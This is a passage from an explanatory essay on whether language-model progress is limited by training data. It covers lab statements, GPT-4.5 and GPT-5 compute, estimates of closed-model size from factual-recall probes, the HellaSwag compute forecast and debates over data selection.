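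They also doubt that images and video would fill the gap. They estimate that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. They give no range for either figure, and both depend on how many tokens an image counts as, for which estimates vary enormously.

### What the laboratories say about the limit

People who train the largest models have described data as a growing problem. Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that computing power keeps growing while data does not, because there is only one internet.

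In a 2025 video about GPT-4.5, members of the OpenAI team that built it said the company had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data became the tighter limit with GPT-4.5. Compute was still not plentiful, since the team had to spread the training run over several clusters of chips. They expected progress to come from many improvements of perhaps 10% or 20% each in how much a model learns from its data. Four improvements of 20% would be worth about as much as doubling the amount of text.

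*Pre-training isn't dead* argues that GPT-4.5 did about as well as its compute predicted, although it disappointed many users. The essay used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 was on or above that trend. The improvement looked small partly because OpenAI had released several better-trained models since GPT-4, and o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, outperformed it on some tests.

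OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the high returns from later training, mainly reinforcement learning on reasoning. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on everything afterwards. With the new reasoning methods, they could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to refine could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to refine.

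OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because that would have taken more experiments, more special training data and more time than it had, with competitors gaining ground. The final training run was smaller, but OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

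GPT-5 is weak evidence that pretraining had run out of text, because a company with a cheaper way to improve a model will use it first, whether or not the expensive way still works. Epoch AI expected the gains from the cheaper method to run out within about a year, after which GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that a lack of good pretraining text could prevent this. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, as AFP reported in September 2026, but without a public compute figure, nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

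### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 paper by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, estimates the size of closed models from their factual recall. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it can answer correctly only if it has stored the year or guesses it. Since storing facts takes parameters, a model that recalls more rare facts should have more parameters.

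Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from common knowledge to facts that hardly any model gets right. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one real paper, system or colleague. Li used six models of increasing size to set the boundaries between tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7 billion does not.

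He then tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their scores. The published estimates imply

accuracy ≈ 0.24 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

By the formula, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. Li also uses the formula to estimate a closed model's size from its score. A score of 72% implies about 1 trillion parameters.

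| Closed model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

These estimates are the sizes of open models that would know as much, and the real sizes may differ. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than 1 trillion parameters.

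Li also dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. This removes faulty questions, but it also strengthens the test's link between model size and score to some extent. The filter doesn't entirely explain that link, since scores on SimpleQA, an independent set of short factual questions, followed size almost as closely in the ten models with published results.

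For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted scores better than the number of parameters used per token, explaining 67% of the variation instead of 41%. This fits the earlier finding that idle parameters can still store facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models of different sizes, also attributes the larger model's big lead on knowledge tests to its extra parameters. At maximum reasoning effort, that model beat every earlier open model by at least 20 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA.

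Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored hardly higher on knowledge than older ones of the same size. Scores rose by 0.13 points per month, which could be chance. They would have risen by 1.3 points per month if they had followed the trend on reasoning tests, where the number of parameters needed for a given score has halved every three and a half months.

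Over the same period, developers increased their training data from about 2 trillion tokens to tens of trillions. If the main obstacle had been that models saw each fact too rarely, models of a given size should have learned many more facts. They didn't, which suggests that the limit is how much a model can store. This isn't proof, because developers also changed what they trained on, and much of the added text may have been code, mathematics or rewritten pages, with few new mentions of obscure subjects.

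### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

A model can answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. Confusing the two can make estimates of a model's size misleading. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. He doesn't conclude that the models shrank, because the newer versions decline to answer far more often and his scoring treats "I don't know" as a mistake.

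Letting a model reason before it answers can recover some facts. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning. Scores rose for 18 of them, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, and its score on the second-hardest tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. It must have stored many facts that it couldn't produce immediately, unless reasoning also improved its guesses.

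On the hardest tier, reasoning made no difference on average. Even the best models scored only about 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Most of the remaining facts are probably either missing from the parameters or stored too weakly for reasoning to retrieve, but the scores don't show which.

Recall also depends on the prompt. An OpenAI chart had suggested that small models identified every American president as George Washington. The blogger nostalgebraist instead gave GPT-2 models a plain chronological list of presidents and checked their predictions for each next name. The right president was often among a small model's ten most likely answers even when it wasn't the first. A test that accepts only one answer misses this weak kind of knowledge.

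A famous subject doesn't guarantee that a model knows every fact about it. Li grouped institutions and places by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them:

| Wikipedia editions | Name recalled | Founding year recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

People who mention a famous bridge usually give its name but rarely the year it opened. Models seem to need repeated exposure to each specific fact, and some facts about a popular subject appear much less often than others. The last group contains only 39 questions, so its lower score on questions about years may be partly due to chance.

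Recognition of researchers follows a similar pattern. Citation counts and a related measure of academic impact explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised a researcher. Models recognised researchers at least 86% of the time if they had their own Wikipedia page or their names were attached to very widely used software. Tutorials, blog posts and manuals probably repeat those names in many different sentences, the kind of variety that made biographies retrievable in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

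### A billion hours on a graphics card

Two old forecasts show how hard it is to predict what more training will bring. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gave models the start of a video caption or a how-to article and asked them to choose the most sensible of four endings. A model had written the three wrong endings, and the researchers repeatedly replaced the ones that another model could easily reject. People chose correctly 95.6% of the time. BERT-Large, the best model tested, scored 47.3%, where guessing would score 25%.

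The researchers plotted the scores of several models against the time each would have taken to pretrain on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Extending the line to human accuracy gave 10⁹ hours, or more than 100,000 years. They concluded that progress would need better methods. They also worried that a model might need an exponential number of examples, because people rarely write down things as obvious as how long to stop at a red light.

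OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. The card can do about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per second at standard precision, so a billion hours at a third of that speed would be

10⁹ × 3,600 × 1.3 × 10¹³ × 1/3 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That figure is very close to estimates of GPT-4's training compute. The match is partly luck, because Zellers and colleagues compared machines mainly by memory speed, and the card is several times faster at lower precision. GPT-4 also had better methods and data than BERT, and its training text may have included some of the test questions. Still, an amount of compute that sounded absurd in 2019 was available four years later, and models trained with it chose sensible endings about as often as people do. Ordinary text evidently contained enough information about everyday events for this test, though perhaps not for tests of physical understanding from video.

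### Whether lower loss would mean more intelligence

The second forecast was instead too pessimistic. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, Nostalgebraist, posting as nost (2021), accepted that more compute and data would keep lowering the loss, perhaps until only the unpredictable part of text remained, and that a perfect text predictor would have a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that models would become noticeably smarter soon enough to matter. He thought the important abilities might come only with the last small reductions in loss, which would take an impossible amount of compute.

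He thought that larger models mostly made existing abilities more reliable. GPT-2 could already write text that resembled reasoning for a sentence or two, and GPT-3 could keep it up for longer before making the same kind of mistake. He expected future models to be useful but "banal", and to achieve little through abstract reasoning. By the time he published the draft, he no longer agreed with all of it.

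The blogger janus replied in the comments that greater reliability can amount to a new ability. By the same arithmetic as in Byrnes's 20-step problem, raising the success rate at each step of a 100-step task from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 0.003% to 37%, so a model that improves steadily would seem to acquire the ability suddenly. Current models solve long problems in mathematics and programming that GPT-3 could not, so the prediction that little would come of abstract reasoning was wrong.

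The narrower doubt about pretraining alone has held up better. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and many users hardly noticed the difference. Most of the later gains in reasoning came with better-chosen data and reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much a model would have improved from lower loss on web text alone.

### Rare skills and the choice of data

A model trained on raw web text learns forum slang, celebrity news and advertising long before graduate mathematics, because learning them reduces the loss more. This hardly mattered in the days of GPT-2, because almost any improvement at predicting the web also made a model better at spelling, grammar and answering simple questions. The skills developers now want, such as proving new theorems, finding security flaws or building a whole program, are rare in ordinary text, so a model trained on the web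 would need to be very large and have an enormous corpus to learn them.

A model can learn material such as mathematics and code sooner if developers make it more common in the training data. This probably explains much of why small recent models are better at both than far larger old ones. Such material isn't necessarily harder for a network to learn than everyday writing. A mathematics textbook can be easier to predict than a stranger's blog, because each line follows from the ones before, while the blogger may mention any friend or change the subject at any moment. Where good examples are too rare, developers pay people to do the tasks and record their work, or have models generate examples.

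Villalobos and colleagues were less hopeful about selecting data. They cited one study in which selection helped about as much as having 20% more text, and another in which it helped less than tripling the dataset. But the 20% figure is the benefit of picking better pages from an existing web collection. Adding thousands of worked proofs changes what a model is trained to do, and the benefit may barely show in the average loss.

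Li's comparison of benchmarks is consistent with a large effect from the choice of pretraining text. At a fixed size, open models gained about 2 percentage points per month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science reasoning questions, but only 0.03 points on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. A model can learn a compact procedure from better data without getting larger, but each unrelated fact takes up more of its capacity. The comparison can't show how much of the GPQA gain came from the pretraining text, because reinforcement learning improved over the same months and developers had good reason to prepare their models for a popular test.
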